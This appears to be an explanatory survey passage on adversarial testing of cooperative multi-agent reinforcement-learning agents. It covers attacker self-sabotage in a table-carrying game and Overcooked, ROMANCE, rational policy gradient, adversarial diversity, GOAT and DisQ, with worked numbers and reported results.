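A small game based on an example by Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* illustrates the problem with numbers. Two players have to carry a table through one of two doors. The target picks a door, and its partner can either pick a door or drop the table. Both players receive the score shown.

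| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner drops the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target goes left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Target goes right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to minimise the score always drops the table, so a target that always goes left and a target that picks each door half the time both score −1. With a partner who always goes right, the first target scores 0 and the second averages 0.5. The attack hides this difference, and a target trained against it would have nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call the partner's behaviour *self-sabotage*.

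The same thing happens in Overcooked, a video game that researchers often use to study cooperation. Two chefs share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points per soup. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker could just stand at the delivery point. A useful search therefore has to restrict the attacker, and the restriction determines which failures count against the target.

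### Hand-written tests

Knott and colleagues wrote tests by hand, as programmers do for ordinary software, instead of using an attacker. Some tests put the agent in an unusual situation, such as holding the wrong object. Others give it an awkward partner, such as one that keeps trying to deliver a soup while the agent stands in the way. A few require memory, because the agent has to notice that its partner has stopped playing and take over the work.

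A failure counts only if the right response is obvious to a person, so Knott and colleagues discarded ambiguous situations. To check that the tests could be passed, they ran a hand-built planning program, which scored 86% on unusual situations, 95% on awkward partners and 75% on the memory tests. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall.

The tests also revealed improvements that average scores did not. When Knott and colleagues started training games from situations in recorded human play, the agents generally did better on the tests, but their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. However, a hand-written test covers only what its designers thought of or noticed while playing with the agents.

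### Attackers with a limited number of moves

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, a method that allows limited sabotage of a team of units in small StarCraft II battles. An attacker chooses when to interfere and with which unit, and forces that unit to take the action that its own network rates worst. The attacker can do this only a fixed number of times per battle, so a failure means that the team could not cope with a few malfunctions.

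ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers and trains the team against a selection of them. It measures how differently each new attacker and the most similar one in the archive choose their victims. If the difference is large enough, it adds the new attacker to the archive. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random, whereas MAP-Elites would keep the better one. When the archive is full, it removes the oldest attacker.

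On one map, a team with ordinary training won 93% of its battles without interference and 27% when attackers could interfere eight times. The team trained with ROMANCE won 98% without interference and 82% under attack. A team trained against a group of attackers without the archive won 64% under attack. When attackers could interfere 14 times, far more than in training, the ROMANCE team won 42% and the ordinary team won 3%.

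The attackers in these tests were new, but they came from further runs of ROMANCE, so the tests favour the team that trained with it. The results still show that many of the ordinary team's defeats were avoidable, since another team with the same units won under the same kind of attack. But the tests cover emergencies, and a team that handles a malfunctioning unit well might still fail with a healthy partner that has different habits.

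### Partners that make sense to someone

Lauffer and colleagues address that second kind of failure. They require the attacker to be *rational*, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. In the table game, going right is the best response to a partner who goes right, so the attacker may do it. The attacker may not drop the table, because that is never a best response.

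The worst rational partner for a target that always goes left is therefore one who always goes right. The target scores 0 with this partner, and it could improve by going right more often. If it goes left with probability *p*, it averages *p* with a partner who always goes left and 1 − *p* with one who always goes right. The lower of these two averages is highest at *p* = ½, where both are 0.5.

In zero-sum games the requirement changes nothing, because an attacker that minimises the target's score is already playing a best response to the target.

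As written, the requirement does not rule out sabotage in games like Overcooked. If one chef blocks the delivery point for the whole game, the score is zero whatever the other chef does, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to the blocker. In practice, protection against sabotage has to come from how the attacker learns.

### How rational policy gradient trains an attacker

*Rational policy gradient* trains the attacker to score well with another policy, the *manipulator*, in a separate copy of the game. It trains the manipulator to give the attacker habits that work badly with the target, but it never trains the attacker itself to hurt the target. Each round has four steps.

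1. Copy the attacker and train the copy briefly with the manipulator.
2. Let the copy play with the target.
3. Adjust the manipulator so that the same brief training would have produced a copy that scores worse with the target.
4. Train the real attacker with the manipulator for one step.

Write θ for the attacker's network weights and φ for the manipulator's. U is the score of those two together, and V is the attacker's score with the target. With one step of brief training, the first three steps are

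θ′ = θ + α ∇<sub>θ</sub> U(θ, φ)

φ ← φ − β ∇<sub>φ</sub> V(θ′),

where α and β are step sizes. V depends on the manipulator only through θ′, so the second line has to trace how the manipulator's play changes what the attacker learns.

In the table game, suppose the target always goes left and dropping the table is not yet an option. If the attacker goes right with probability *p* and the manipulator with probability *q*, their average score together is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The slope of this in *p* is 2*q* − 1, which is zero at *q* = 0.5, so the attacker doesn't change. If the manipulator raises *q* to 0.9, the slope becomes 0.8, and a gradient step of size 0.1 moves *p* from 0.5 to 0.58. The attacker's average score with the target then falls from 0.50 to 0.42. When dropping is allowed, the manipulator still can't teach the attacker to do it, because dropping scores −1 with every manipulator.

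A manipulator that exploited the loophole by blocking the delivery point would also teach nothing, because the attacker's score would never vary. However, Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the method ends with a rational attacker.

The attacker also trains a little with the target. Otherwise, the manipulator could lower the score simply by keeping the attacker away from situations that arise with the target, so that the attacker wouldn't learn how to act in them. Too much of this training removes the manipulator's influence.

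### Flaws the rational attacks found

Lauffer and colleagues attacked an agent trained by self-play in Overcooked's smallest kitchen. Paired with a copy of itself, the agent scored 240 points, or twelve soups. An ordinary attacker blocked the plate dispenser, while the rational attacker walked round the kitchen counterclockwise. With the rational attacker, the score fell to 4.6, less than one soup every four games (the project's website gives zero). The agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise and couldn't adapt. The flaw is convincing because a human partner could easily walk counterclockwise too.

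They also adapted the regret idea behind MADRID. In the regret-based attack, another agent learns to work with the attacker, and the attacker looks for behaviour that leads to a high score when paired with this agent but a low score when paired with the target.

The table compares the attacks in a version of the game STORM where players can't see each other's position. Players collect red and green coins, and both earn a point when they meet and show the same colour. The numbers are the targets' average scores.

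| How the target trained | At end of training | Ordinary attack | Rational attack | Rational regret-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational attackers | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational regret-based attackers | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary attacker collected no coins, so every target scored zero. The self-play agent scored 0.96 under the plain rational attack but 0.16 under the regret-based one. The plain attack tries to minimise the score, so a perfect version would have reached 0.16 or lower, but it missed the harmful partner that the regret-based search found. As with the early attacks on AlphaZero, a target's good result may only mean that the attacker trained poorly.

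### Sets of policies that don't work together

Another way to find different habits is *adversarial diversity*, which trains several policies to score well with themselves and badly with one another. This also encourages sabotage, as this game from Lauffer and colleagues shows. One player chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and both receive the score.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
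| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible pairs are A with C and B with E. Each scores 1, and mixing players from different pairs gives 0. Suppose the search adds up the pairs' own scores and subtracts a quarter of the mixed scores, the weight that Lauffer and colleagues used. The sensible pairs have a total of 2. Replacing C with D lowers the first pair's score to 0.9, but B with D scores −1, and subtracting a quarter of that adds 0.25, so the total rises to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15. The search therefore selects D, even though C scores higher with both A and B.

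CoMeDi, an earlier remedy, is designed to stop agents from recognising whether they are playing with their own partner or a stranger, so that they can't sabotage only strangers. That doesn't help here, because D hurts strangers without needing to recognise them.

In the small kitchen, ordinary adversarial diversity produced policies that scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other, and CoMeDi's scored 220 and 2. The videos show agents blocking the plate dispenser, so these gaps are not good evidence of variety. With the rationality requirement, the policies scored 240 both with themselves and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real diversity.

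Yet the rational attack had found that a difference in walking direction was harmful in the same kitchen. The two results are compatible, because an agent that can handle both directions loses nothing by doing so. A search for policies that can't work together may therefore miss a habit that makes a less flexible target fail.

Such a search can also leave a weakness in place. In STORM, a policy trained with the rational version of adversarial diversity scored only 0.25 against the regret-based attack, hardly better than the self-play agent. The method also took about six times as long as self-play.

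### Searching among simulated partners

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) restrict the attacker to partners that a generative model can imitate. They trained the model on 100,000 Overcooked games between simulated cooperative agents, then froze it. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner with a particular style of play. Their method, GOAT, searches for lists that produce difficult partners while the target learns to work with them.

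GOAT scores a partner by its regret, which is how much better the partner does with a copy of itself than with the target. Suppose one partner earns 200 points with its copy and 60 with the target, so its regret is 140. Another stands in a corner and earns nothing with either, so its regret is 0. A search only for low scores with the target would choose the second partner. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried such a search, it did find useless partners like this, so the frozen model was evidently not enough to keep them out.

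The target fails here if it does worse with a partner than the partner's own copy does. This standard can be harsh on the target, because the copy is already adapted to the partner's habits, while the target has to learn them.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the resulting agent with 40 people, each of whom played six rounds with different agents. In the more complex of two kitchens, it scored 38% more than the previous best method, GAMMA, which draws partners from a generative model at random. The scores did not differ significantly in the other kitchen, possibly because both agents were close to the best possible score. GAMMA is a good comparison because it differs mainly in lacking the search. But some reported p-values are as small as 10<sup>−181</sup>, which is implausible for 240 rounds, so the significance tests probably treated related measurements as independent.

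The test shows that practising with difficult partners can help an agent work with people, but it doesn't show how many different flaws the search found. GOAT also depends on the games used to train its model. If all the simulated chefs in those games walked clockwise, the search might never produce one who walks counterclockwise.

### Changing the start instead of the partner

A search that changes only the starting situation, as MADRID does, can't sabotage the team. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) applies this approach to teams in which each agent estimates the future score. Since the agents share a reward, their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent expects 100 and its teammate expects 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. The paper's method, DisQ, adds up these gaps over all pairs of agents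 and runs the team only from starting situations with unusually large totals.

In one task, an agent that can't move has to tell another which landmark to walk to. For agents trained separately, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 games, and DisQ combined with a genetic search found 1,008 in 4,444. It didn't always help. In one version of another task, choosing random starts by disagreement led to higher scores than random testing did.

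Gross and colleagues count a game as a failure if its score is among roughly the lowest 5% in random testing. A game that starts with a distant landmark could count as a failure even if both agents play perfectly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone can't show whether poor coordination caused a failure. Replaying the same starts with another team, as MADRID does with its reference policies, would help distinguish failures caused by poor coordination from those caused by unlucky starts.
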